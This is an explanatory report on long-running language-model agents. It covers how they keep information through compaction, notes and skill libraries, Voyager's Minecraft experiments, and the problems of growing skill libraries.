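# Long-running language-model agents that rely on notes and skill libraries

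## How an agent with fixed weights keeps working for weeks

A long-running language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, to work on a task for days, weeks or months. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Since 2023, researchers and companies have used these agents to play video games, run small shops and write large programs, in runs that can take tens of thousands of steps.

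Training fixes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a text, and nothing that happens during the run changes them. The model also cannot take in the whole run at once, because it can process only a limited amount of text at a time. If an agent finds something out in the first week and needs it in the third, the information has to be kept as text in a summary, a file of notes, or a stored procedure that the agent can load again. How well this works matters to a dispute about AI risk, since some observers see the lack of lasting learning as a reason to think that present systems cannot become dangerous general agents.

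### The loop and the window

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (September 2025) defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is any operation that the surrounding software offers the model, such as reading a file, running a command or pressing a button in a game. At each step, the model receives a text and produces the name of a tool with its inputs. The software runs the tool and appends the result to the text, and the next step starts from this longer text. Engineers call this software the harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines it as the loop, the tools, the handling of context and the limits on what the agent may do.

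The interface programs use to call Claude keeps no record between calls, so the harness resends the instructions, the tool descriptions and all earlier actions at every step. All of this must fit in the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. Developers measure the window in tokens, pieces of text that average slightly less than a word.

A context window can fill up quickly. In *Context engineering*, a demonstration for developers who use Anthropic's models, Isabella He (2026) had an agent compare eight synthetic review documents on organisms used in ageing research. Each document was about 41,000 tokens long. The first request to the model was 1,058 tokens. The request grew to 166,043 tokens after four documents and 335,279 by the final answer, when the documents made up 96% of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has a window of 1 million tokens, finished in five turns.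 A model with a 200,000-token window, the limit for earlier Claude models, would have stopped after the third turn because the interface rejects requests that exceed the window.

Larger windows postpone that stop, but the more tokens a window holds, the less accurately the model recalls any one of them, a problem engineers call context rot. Anthropic attributes this partly to the architecture, which relates every token to every other, so that *n* tokens produce *n*² pairs, and partly to training data, in which long texts are rarer than short ones. The decline is gradual and is milder in some models than in others.

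### Four ways past the window

Compaction replaces the earlier part of a run with a summary so that the same run can continue. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model writes the summary itself. It keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, drops redundant tool output, and continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. When Isabella He repeated the ageing task with compaction switched on, a summary of about 2,783 tokens replaced all eight documents, and the next step began at 5,635 tokens. Of six details checked, the summary kept the three central facts, such as the lifespan of a roundworm, and lost the three figures from the appendix tables. This was a single run, and Isabella He had picked the appendix figures expecting them to be lost, so the result shows that compaction can lose such details but not how often it does. Developers can rewrite the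 instructions for the summary, for example to require every effect size, but they have to guess which details later steps will need.

In a context reset, the harness clears the window completely and starts a fresh agent from a written handoff that sets out the state of the work and the next steps. Anthropic explained in March 2026 that its engineers had needed resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it approached what it took to be the limit of its window, a behavior they call "context anxiety". Compaction alone did not stop this. Resets did, but they used extra tokens, added delay and made the new agent depend completely on the handoff. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked the behavior, so the engineers dropped the resets and relied on compaction to manage the growing context.

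Notes are files that the agent writes during a run and reads again later. The agent can write them at any time, well before the context window fills. Anthropic's memory tool gives the model a folder with commands to view, create, edit, rename and delete files. In a coding project, the agent often keeps a progress file that lists for the next session what is done, what is broken and what comes next. Claude has also used notes to play Pokémon Red over thousands of game steps. In Anthropic's own tests, a memory folder raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for search agents, from 60.4% to 67.2%.

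A skill is a stored procedure, written as program code or instructions, for something the agent may have to do again. An early example is Voyager, a Minecraft agent that stores its skills as code. A skill library is a collection of skills with a way to find the one that fits the task. In Anthropic's version, the harness puts a short description of every skill in the context window at the start, and the model opens a skill's full text only when a task requires it.

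Notes and skills both depend on retrieval, which means selecting which stored material enters the context window. The harness can load files in advance, as Claude Code does with its standing project instructions, or the agent can keep only file names in the window and open or search the files as it works. Loading in advance uses part of the window on text that may be irrelevant. Searching is slower and works only if the agent looks in the right place.

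### One fact and four places to lose it

A coding agent might discover on its second day that two tests fail whenever they run at the same time, because both use the same network port. It adds a note to run them one after the other. Nine days later, a new session is about to run all the tests in parallel to save time, but it reads the note and runs those two separately. The agent could have lost this fact at four points between observing it and using it.

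| Where the agent loses the fact | What would happen in the example |
|---|---|
| Writing | The agent reruns the tests and moves on without a note, or it notes that they "fail at random" |
| Storage | While tidying its files, the agent deletes the line or shortens it until the instruction is gone |
| Retrieval | The line survives in a file that the new session never opens |
| Use | The new session reads the line and starts the tests in parallel anyway |

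This classification is the report's own, not an established taxonomy, and applies to every case below. It also covers compaction, because a summary is a stored text. Leaving a fact out of the first summary is a failure of writing, while dropping it from a later one is a failure of storage. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a podcaster who writes about AI progress, describes a failure of writing from his work with Claude Code. The agent would often reverse an optimisation they had worked out together because the summary did not include the reason for it.

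When an agent fails to record a fact, or storage loses it, the fact is gone unless another copy exists. If the agent only fails to open the right file, it may still open that file later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system built around this difference. The system logs every event in a run outside the context window, and the harness can fetch any part of the log later. The agent can therefore recover a fact that a summary left out, but something has to prompt it to look.

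A remedy for one kind of loss can also make another more likely. Loading every note into the window at the start would prevent retrieval failures, but the model would then have to find the one relevant line in a longer text, where context rot makes a failure of use more likely. All four losses look the same from the outside, because in each the agent repeats a mistake it has already made. Telling them apart requires checking the files and the record of the run.

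### What 500 summaries do to a fact

A made-up example gives a sense of scale. Suppose that a run takes 50,000 steps and that each step adds 2,000 tokens. The run then produces 100 million tokens, enough to fill a 200,000-token window 500 times, and the harness compacts about 500 times. Suppose also that each summary has a 1% chance of dropping a given fact. The probability that a fact from the start of the run survives to the end is

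0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066, or about 0.7%.

Half of all such facts are lost after 69 summaries. For a fact to have an even chance of lasting the whole run, the loss per summary would have to fall to about 0.14%. A window of 1 million tokens would reduce the number of summaries to 100, but only 37% of the facts would survive.

Some facts are more likely than others to be lost in compaction. A summary is likely to repeat the goal of the task every time, while a figure from an appendix may disappear at the first compaction. The rate of loss also depends on the model. On BrowseComp, another search benchmark, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% regardless of its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same set-up. Anthropic credits a better choice of what to keep, though some of the gain may come from stronger models searching better.

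Keeping a fact in a file avoids the repeated loss, because the agent writes it once and compaction doesn't change it. The agent must still write the fact correctly, find it later and act on it. Finding it is an extra step, since a summary is always in the context window. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, all three succeed in about 86% of cases, however many compactions happen in between. This advantage holds only if the file is left unchanged, because an agent that regularly rewrites its notes risks losing each fact at every rewrite, much as it would at every compaction.

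### The dispute over learning

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience during use, and in this dispute usually through changes to the model's weights. Methods for it exist in research. In one proposed by Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research, a model periodically stops taking input and moves what it picked up during use into its long-term weights, as Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports. People disagree about how far agents can get without such methods.

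Sceptics hold that notes do not amount to learning. Patel compares an agent with a series of saxophone students, each of whom makes one attempt, leaves, and passes written instructions to the next. He argues that no set of instructions would let a newcomer play well at the first try. In his view, people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice, and a model that starts every session afresh does none of this in a lasting way. In June 2025 he put even odds on AI learning a white-collar job as readily as a person by 2032. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added that the laboratories' effort to train models in one skill after another makes little sense if a human-like learner is close. In August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he again denied that an AI restricted to writing files from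 session to session could do whole jobs as competently as people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has agreed with him about the bottleneck, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. The related argument about risk is that a system that cannot master an unfamiliar job over months also cannot carry out a long and difficult plan against human resistance, so present systems cannot become dangerous general agents. Patel does not go that far. He called a misaligned superintelligence in 2028 plausible, and he expects very fast change once continual learning works.

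Others think that notes, long context and better models may be enough. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that broad training already supplies much of what a person learns on the job, and learning within the context window supplies more. He granted that learning in context is weaker and shorter-lived than human learning, but said a million tokens can hold what a person would need days or weeks to read. He said the two together "may just be enough" for systems that amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center", and that perhaps all of the safety implications could arrive without continual learning. He also gave continual learning a good chance of being solved within a year or two. Epoch AI, a research institute, also treats very long context as a possible route to continual learning and has reported context lengths growing thirtyfold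 a year, though it judged existing windows too short for much of it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's essay in 2025, doubted that learning was the main obstacle in most useful work. He argued that coding agents of the time fell short of three hours of human effort because they were confused or bad at acting as agents. Amodei's main evidence also comes from programming, where he rarely hears complaints that the model lacks a year's familiarity with the company. Patel objected that a codebase is itself an external memory, and said he did not know how many other jobs have one. Amodei took this as support for his own side, because if a model can read into its window what a new engineer needs six months to absorb, reading already takes the place of learning on the job.

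## Voyager, a Minecraft agent that stores its skills as code

In May 2023, researchers at NVIDIA, Caltech and three other universities released Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing programs with GPT-4 and keeping the ones that work. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presented it as the first lifelong learning agent of its kind to run on a language model, although GPT-4's weights never changed.

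A Minecraft player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world of blocks and gathers materials to make tools. Each tool gives access to harder materials: a wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone one can mine iron, and an iron one can mine diamond. Players call this sequence the technology tree. The game sets no fixed goal, so an agent exploring it has to choose its own tasks.

Voyager's harness builds a new prompt for every call to the model instead of keeping a running transcript, so the agent never needs compaction. Only the state of the game, the lists of completed and failed tasks, and the skill library carry over from one task to the next.

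### From a proposed task to a stored program

Each cycle begins with the automatic curriculum, in which GPT-4 proposes the next task. The prompt includes the overall aim of discovering "as many diverse things as possible", the character's inventory and surroundings, and the tasks it has completed or failed. GPT-4 is told to propose one short task that is new but not too hard, such as mining three logs. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, supplies background by generating questions about the game and answering them.

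The harness then searches the library. GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for solving the task, and another model turns this suggestion and feedback from the game into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so the harness compares the new embedding with those of the stored skills' descriptions and puts the code of the five closest skills in the prompt.

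GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript function for the task. The function can call the retrieved skills, the commands of Mineflayer (an open-source library for controlling Minecraft characters) and eight functions the researchers wrote for jobs such as mining a type of block or killing a creature. The researchers instruct GPT-4 to make the function generic, because later functions will build on it, and to have it check for the items it needs before using them.

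When the harness runs the function, the game returns messages about problems, such as needing seven more ingots to craft an iron chestplate. Faulty code produces error messages, as when GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, which does not exist in Minecraft. A second call to GPT-4, the critic, receives the task and the character's state after the program has run, and decides whether the task is complete. If it isn't, the critic suggests a remedy, and GPT-4 rewrites the function using the game messages, the code errors and the critique.

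If the critic approves the result, GPT-3.5 describes the function in at most six sentences, and the harness stores the code under the embedding of that description. After four unsuccessful rounds, the harness lists the task as failed and gets another from the curriculum, which may propose the failed task again later.

The agent adds a program to its library only if the program passes. When a task fails, the agent keeps the task's name but not the code or the reason for the failure. A lesson from a failed attempt therefore survives only if a later passing program happens to include it.

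### A furnace inside a smelting skill

Wang and colleagues print one stored skill, smeltFiveRawIron, that calls another, craftFurnace. The agent would have built the two roughly as follows. When the character has cobblestone, the curriculum proposes crafting a furnace. GPT-4 writes craftFurnace, the critic finds a furnace in the inventory, and the harness stores the function. Later, when the character has raw iron and coal, the curriculum proposes smelting five pieces of iron. Smelting needs a furnace, so the search returns craftFurnace among the five closest skills, and GPT-4 calls it in the new function.

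The printed code checks the inventory for a furnace and runs craftFurnace if there is none. It then finds a free spot beside the character, places the furnace and smelts the iron with coal. Any later program that needs iron ingots can call smeltFiveRawIron, so GPT-4 doesn't have to work out the furnace steps again.

A fault in one function also affects the functions that call it. Another printed skill, craftWoodenPlanks, turns a log into planks. If the inventory holds no log, the function mines one, but then chooses the plank type from its earlier search, which found nothing. The crafting command therefore receives no item name and fails. The function works when a log is already in the inventory, as was presumably the case when the critic approved it. This bug does little harm, because a second attempt succeeds using the newly mined log. But a single success is a weak test of code that other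 programs will call in different situations.

The critic also has limited evidence, because it is given the final inventory but not what the character held before the program ran. One example in its instructions counts a zombie as killed because the inventory contains rotten flesh, which zombies drop, but the flesh could have come from an earlier fight. Wang and colleagues mention the opposite error, in which the critic sometimes failed to recognise string in the inventory as evidence that the character had beaten a spider. They do not report how often either error occurred.

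### Results against three other agents

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three existing agent designs, which they adapted because none had been built for Minecraft. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, Reflexion adds reflection on earlier mistakes, and AutoGPT splits a large goal into subgoals. The researchers told these three to explore the world and get as many items as possible. Every agent had three trials of 160 prompting iterations, and in each iteration it wrote and ran code.

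Voyager found 63, 58 and 67 different items in its three trials. AutoGPT, the next best agent, found 11, 22 and 25, while ReAct and Reflexion never found more than five. This comparison is the basis for the claim that Voyager found 3.3 times as many items as earlier methods. The journal version, *Voyager* by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), lowers the figure to 3.1. Voyager also travelled 2.3 times as far as the other agents and crossed 5 to 12 kinds of terrain per trial, while the others crossed 1 to 5.

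The next table gives the average number of iterations before an agent made its first tool of each material, with the number of successful trials in brackets.

| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |
| Reflexion | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |
| AutoGPT | 92 (3 of 3) | 94 (3 of 3) | 135 (3 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |
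| Voyager without its library | 7 (3 of 3) | 9 (3 of 3) | 29 (3 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |
| Voyager | 6 (3 of 3) | 11 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) | 102 (1 of 3) |

The often-quoted claim that Voyager is 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT refers to making a wooden tool, which took AutoGPT 92 iterations and Voyager 6. Voyager was 8.5 times faster for stone tools and 6.4 times faster for iron tools. AutoGPT's trials differed so much that these multiples are unreliable. The list of items from one of its trials contains no tools, although the table shows AutoGPT making wooden, stone and iron tools in all three. That trial apparently continued well past the end of the list, and with only three trials, one slow result raises the average a lot.

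### What the library contributed

AutoGPT lacked the curriculum, the critic and the library, so we can't tell from its low scores which of them mattered. Wang and colleagues therefore removed or replaced one part of Voyager at a time and counted the items each version found.

| Change to Voyager | Effect on the number of items found |
|---|---|
| Random tasks in place of the curriculum | 93% fewer |
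| GPT-3.5 writes the programs in place of GPT-4 | about 82% fewer (GPT-4 found 5.7 times as many) |
| No critic | 73% fewer |
| No skill library | progress levelled off late in the run; no percentage given |
| A fixed list of ten tasks leading to a diamond | fewer; no percentage given |
| No messages from the game | fewer; no percentage given |
| No error messages from the code | fewer; no percentage given |

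The random version drew its tasks from 101 items that Voyager had obtained, so it could assign a difficult item before the character had the tools to get it. In the GPT-3.5 version, GPT-4 still chose the tasks and judged the results, so the large drop came from weaker programming alone. Replacing GPT-4 with a slightly newer version of it made little difference.

The evidence that the skill library helps is weaker for exploration. Without the library, Voyager averaged 29 iterations to reach iron tools instead of 21, but it reached stone tools two iterations earlier. The iron results varied across trials by about 11 iterations without the library and 7 with it, so the difference could be chance. Only the full version made a diamond tool, in one of three trials.

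A test in a new world better isolates the effect of the library. The researchers placed the character in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four tasks it had not attempted before, with at most 50 iterations for each. GPT-4 split each task into subgoals for both Voyager and AutoGPT. The table again shows average iterations and successful attempts.

| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
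|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager with its library | 19 (3 of 3) | 18 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) | 18 (3 of 3) |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (2 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) | none (0 of 3) | 30 (2 of 3) |
| AutoGPT | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |

The library reduced the number of iterations by 22% to 47%, depending on the task, but Voyager still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without it. So the library mostly saved time on things that GPT-4 could work out again. The tasks were also similar to earlier ones. In one exploration trial, Voyager had already made a diamond sword, a gold ingot and a clock.

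Voyager's library probably helped another agent too. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own and succeeded in 4 of 12 with the library. If the library made no difference and the 24 attempts were independent, all four successes would occur in the attempts with the library about 5% of the time. Even with the library, AutoGPT did far worse than Voyager did without it. Both agents split the tasks in the same way, so the main remaining difference was Voyager's critic. AutoGPT treats a subgoal as finished when a program runs without an error, even if the character has not obtained the item.

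Retrieval worked well at this scale. In 309 tests, the search ranked the right skill first 80.2% of the time and in the top five 96.5% of the time. However, a run of 160 iterations can store at most 160 programs, and much larger libraries have redundant entries and more retrieval failures.

### What GPT-4 knew and what the interface supplied

GPT-4 had learned a lot about Minecraft in training. Wang and colleagues let GPT-3.5 consult a Minecraft wiki but describe this as optional, because the model already understood the game well. *Lomekwi* (2026), a paper on how agents discover tools, gives the example of obtaining rotten flesh. A player with no knowledge of the game has to meet a zombie and recognise that zombies drop the flesh. GPT-4 already knew that zombies drop it, so Voyager's success is weak evidence of how well an agent would make discoveries in an unfamiliar world.

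In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2024) reran Voyager with GPT-4-turbo, a later version of the original model. In the normal game, it made wooden tools after 8 steps and iron tools after 27, on average, and obtained diamonds in two of three trials, close to the original results. They then changed the crafting recipes so that the model's knowledge of them was wrong. Voyager now needed 95 steps for a wooden tool and 152 for a stone one, failed to make either in one of the three trials, and never made an iron tool within the 200-step limit.

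The comparison overstates the effect of missing knowledge, because Yu and Lu left Voyager's feedback messages unchanged. The agent could still receive a message to gather the old recipe's ingredients, which is worse than receiving no message. Their agent, ADAM, works out what each action requires by removing items from the inventory and trying again. It obtained diamonds in two of three trials with the changed recipes, although it chose from 41 prepared actions rather than writing code.

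Voyager also received information about the game as text, not images. The harness listed the blocks within 32 blocks of the character, the creatures nearby, the type of landscape and the character's exact coordinates. In tests by Yu and Lu, Voyager found a river in two of three trials with this information and in none of three without it. The curriculum avoided building and placing tasks because the critic could not check the results without images. When people took over the critic's role, the agent built a house and a portal to another region of the game. *VoyagerVision* (2025) added visual input to the design.

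Other parts of the set-up made the game easier. A single call to one of the researchers' functions could carry out a whole fight, and a character that died returned with its inventory intact. Wang and colleagues say they were studying how an agent accumulates skills and had left perception and fine motor control to other work. Each run was also limited to 160 iterations, far fewer than the tens of thousands of steps in later runs, so the experiments cannot show whether a library remains useful after weeks of additions.

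The paper reports several failures that the library did not prevent. The curriculum sometimes included a copper sword or chestplate, which did not exist in the game at the time. GPT-4 tended to use cobblestone as fuel, although cobblestone does not burn in Minecraft, and it called functions that the harness did not offer. The agent got stuck on some tasks and never produced a working program for them. GPT-4 also cost 15 times as much as GPT-3.5, which could not write good enough programs to replace it.

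### Whether Voyager is a lifelong learner

*SimSkill* (2026), which describes an agent for traffic simulation, defines lifelong agents as those that acquire, retain and transfer capability over an extended sequence of interactions, and calls Voyager the seminal example. Voyager retains its skills because the stored code does not change. Its language model's weights are also fixed, which rules out catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on new tasks damages its performance on old ones. The test in a new world supports the claim that these skills transfer, although it included only 12 attempts with the library, and the tasks were similar to earlier ones.

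It is harder to credit Voyager with acquiring its skills, because although it wrote new programs, GPT-4 supplied most of the knowledge about what to make and how. The library also stores only working procedures, so after failing to smelt iron with cobblestone as fuel, Voyager cannot record that cobblestone does not burn. It can avoid the mistake next time only if the search returns a program with the right fuel or GPT-4 gets it right anyway. A run of 160 iterations is also short for learning described as "lifelong". Voyager accumulated reusable procedures, which is a narrower achievement than the lasting improvement on the job that sceptics such as Patel have in mind.

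Later Minecraft agents have gone much further. Odyssey gave its agent a ready-made library of 40 basic and 183 compound skills, partly taken from Voyager. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that without this library, a small model mostly failed to write code that ran. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) describes four agents from Google DeepMind that killed the Ender Dragon, the usual end of the game, in 27 hours and 14 minutes, after 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

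Those agents received no curriculum or skill library, but they were instructed to build reusable tools and keep shared notes. They wrote 42 helper functions that stayed available between programs. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a fault in Mineflayer's crafting command, and a helper function with the fix appears in 655 programs across all four agents. Like Voyager, the agents used Mineflayer and a model with prior knowledge of the game. Faldor and colleagues report only one run, on Easy difficulty, so it is unclear how often the same set-up would succeed.

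## What happens when skill libraries grow

Voyager could store at most 160 programs in a run, but agents can now draw on much larger collections. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2 million skills in public repositories and marketplaces, up from 37,000 in a January 2026 snapshot. Duplicates were removed only within each source, so some skills are counted more than once.

A larger library gives an agent more procedures to use, but growth causes three problems. Near-duplicates can push the needed skill off the short list that the harness retrieves. Similar descriptions can lead the model to choose the wrong skill. And a fault in one skill affects every skill that calls it.

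### The Agent Skills format

The public skills in this count follow the Agent Skills format, which Anthropic made an open standard in December 2025. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill as a folder of instructions, scripts and other resources. The one required file, SKILL.md, starts with a name and a short description. The harness loads only each skill's name and description at the start of a session, which Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* calls progressive disclosure.

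The median SKILL.md is about 1,200 tokens long, so loading 100 skills of that length in full would take 120,000 tokens, more than half of a 200,000-token window. Loading only their names and descriptions at the start would take 5,000 tokens, assuming 50 per skill. The harness can therefore show the model every skill, which relieves the first problem, crowding. But the model still has to choose skills by their descriptions, and this approach doesn't fix faults in the body of a skill. Very large collections also need search, because 20,000 descriptions of this length would fill a 1-million-token window.

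### Near-duplicates crowd out the needed skill

Voyager's harness put the five closest skills in the prompt. If a library holds six versions of a function that builds a furnace and one function that finds coal, a search for help with smelting iron could fill all five places with furnace functions. The coal function would still be in storage, but the model wouldn't see it and would have to write it again, perhaps adding another duplicate.

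Duplicates also make it harder to judge which skills work. Thirty uses of one procedure give a fairly good estimate of its success rate, but if those uses are split evenly among six copies, each copy's estimate is based on only five uses and is much less reliable. The method in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore admits a new skill only if it differs from every active skill and every skill already removed as harmful.

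Better search helps as skill libraries grow, but it takes more computation than comparing short descriptions. According to the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), collections of about 80,000 skills need a search through each skill's full text followed by a second ranking, because names and descriptions leave out implementation details.

### Similar descriptions lead to wrong choices

Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, measured how skill selection changes with library size. The study used artificial libraries of 5 to 200 skills in eight fields, including mathematics, coding and translation. Li generated each task to match one skill, and GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini had to reply with that skill's identifier.

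Both models chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Li fitted the results with the formula

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ),

where N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy in a small library, κ is the size at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o-mini, α was about 0.97, κ about 92 and γ 1.72. These values give an accuracy of 90% with 20 skills, 72% with 50, 45% with 100 and 20% with 200. Li calls the drop a phase transition, but the fitted curve declines smoothly and has no size at which selection suddenly fails.

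Another of Li's experiments tested the effect of similarity separately from that of library size. With 20 clearly different skills, both models always chose correctly. When the library instead held ten pairs of skills with similar descriptions, such as a function for averages and one for sums, accuracy fell to between 70% and 82%. Similarity probably explains much of the decline in the first experiment too, since the full pool of 200 contained five skills for each of 40 narrow categories. GPT-4o, the stronger model, handled similar skills better. When each of ten skills had two similar competitors, it chose correctly 70% of the time, compared with 37% for GPT-4o-mini.

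Li's prompt required the models to name a skill, whereas a working agent can carry on without one. *Skill-Use* (2026) gave agents libraries of 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills that always included the right one. Selection got worse as the library grew from one skill to ten, especially for weaker models, and changed little after that. In most failures with the larger libraries, the agent called no skill. Clearer descriptions may not be enough, because the agent first has to decide that it needs a skill.

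Newer models vary widely in how many skills they can handle. *SkillCoach* (2026) measured skill selection with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed skills and wrong choices. It added real public skills to a library until the score dropped by at least 0.10 and did not recover. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached this point after 26 or 27 additions, and another model after about 194.

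Selection problems also reduce success on whole tasks. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents on 84 SkillsBench tasks, using skills that people had written for those tasks. Agents did best when the harness told them to load all of these skills, worse when they could decide for themselves which to load, and worst when the researchers also added unrelated skills, bringing the total to five. The right skills were available in all three cases, so the drops came from the agents' choices.

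### One fault spreads to every caller

Suppose that 5% of the skills in a library are faulty, independently of one another. A new skill that calls ten others rests on sound parts only if all ten are sound. The probability is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60, or about 60%.

If each of the ten also calls ten others, all different, the new skill depends on 110 skills. The probability that all of them are sound is 0.95^110, or about 0.4%.

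A library can become less reliable as it grows even if the share of faulty skills stays at 5%, because later skills have more earlier skills to call. In *SkillWeaver*, Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) saw an agent that wrote functions for websites begin, after some rounds, to write functions that called earlier ones. One function called another to close an overlay on the page and then two more to narrow the search results.

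The true figure could be better or worse than 60%. Some faults matter only in certain situations, like the one in Voyager's plank function. Faults are also unlikely to be independent, because the same model writes all the skills and may repeat a mistake, and many skills may call the same few basic functions. A fault in one of these functions would affect much of the library, while a library with sound basic functions would do better than the calculation suggests.

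Testing is especially valuable when skills build on one another. If 5% of new skills are faulty and tests catch four out of five of those before the agent stores them, about 1% of the stored skills are faulty. The chance that the ten skills that a larger skill relies on are all sound then rises from 60% to 90%.

### Grouping, merging, testing and deleting

Choosing a skill in two steps can reduce wrong choices. Xiaoxiao Li had the models pick a group first and then one of the three skills in it. In libraries of 60 to 120 skills, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to between 83% and 85%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. The method adds a selection step, and a model that picks the wrong group cannot correct the mistake in the second step. Li also built the libraries from clearly separate groups, which real collections may not have. The skills within a group were near-synonyms,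 such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total", but only one counted as correct, so some of the recorded errors would have been harmless in practice.

Merging skills removes duplicates. The agent in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) compares the embedding of each new skill with those of the stored skills. It merges the new skill with the closest stored one if their cosine similarity is at least 0.8, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. This risks merging skills that sound alike but do different things, such as Li's functions for sums and averages. The agent in *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) can combine overlapping skills into a more general one, but the general skill may lose the details that made the originals useful.

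Deleting unused skills shortens the list. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* describes a harness that removes a skill after five consecutive iterations without use. The agent may then lose a procedure it rarely needs, such as restoring a backup. The agent can also promote a useful skill to a standing rule, which the harness includes in every prompt for writing code. The agent then doesn't risk missing the skill in a search, but the rule uses tokens every time, and a mistake in it affects every task.

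Some methods instead delete skills that perform poorly. *Self-Evolving Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Tool-Augmented Spatial Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that deletes a skill only after a minimum number of uses, so that a few unlucky failures do not remove it. The system then repairs or discards any skills that depended on the deleted one. This directly addresses the spread of faults, but a faulty skill can still do damage until it has failed often enough to be deleted.

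*Selm* (2026) tests the whole library before accepting a change. The system runs the agent on validation tasks and keeps the new version of the library only if it scores higher than the old one. It also bars retired skills from returning under the same name. The test can catch a plausible skill that makes the agent worse, but it requires suitable tasks and a new round of runs for every proposed change.

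All of these rules need reliable information about success. *Beyond Gain* (2026) cites evidence that a judge that passes too much failed work can silently keep bad skills from being deleted. Voyager's critic, which judged from the final inventory, could make this kind of error. A skill's value also changes when developers replace the model, because the new model may be able to do the task without help.

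### Whether agents reuse what they store

Maintaining a library makes sense only if the agent reuses its skills. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) looked for reuse in two mathematics systems whose developers had reported better results with a library. LEGO-Prover writes formal proofs and stores lemmas, which are small proven results that can be used in larger proofs. TroVE answers questions with Python programs and stores functions.

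LEGO-Prover learned more than 20,000 lemmas. Only 1,233 of them appeared in prompts that led to a solution, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. TroVE stored 15 functions while working on 3,201 questions. It reused two of them in correct answers, a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then prevented the systems from sharing skills between problems. Without sharing, LEGO-Prover solved one fewer of the 12 problems tested. Without its library but with the same 15 attempts per question, TroVE did better in three of the four subjects tested. In number theory, its accuracy rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. The researchers think the original gains came mainly from repeated attempts and correcting errors.

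Newer models did not change the result. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) ran LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini and found no lemma copied into more than one proof. The models sometimes adapted a lemma for one proof, but the paper found no sign that the same lemma helped with several.

At equal cost, LEGO-Prover did about as well as a simpler method that has no library. With GPT-4o, it solved 23.8% of a sample of problems and the simpler method solved 23.1%, a difference smaller than the variation between trials. When both methods had 50 attempts per problem, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% and the simpler method 23.1%, but each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much, partly because the system also wrote and revised lemmas.

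This is strong evidence against the claims made for these two systems, but weaker evidence against skill libraries in general. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions TroVE answered are too varied for reuse to help, and that standard Python libraries already cover what the questions have in common.

### Skills written by people and by models

*SkillsBench* tests whether skills help with tasks from working life. It has 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, natural science and software engineering, and a program checks each result. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task three times with skills written by people and three times without.

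The human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. Skills helped most when the model lacked a specific procedure. In one task, the agent had to find measuring stations at risk of flooding. Agents without a skill improvised statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that named the standard statistical method for flood frequencies and the functions to call, they passed 68.5% of the time. Pass rates rose by 28.8 points in natural science, 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics.

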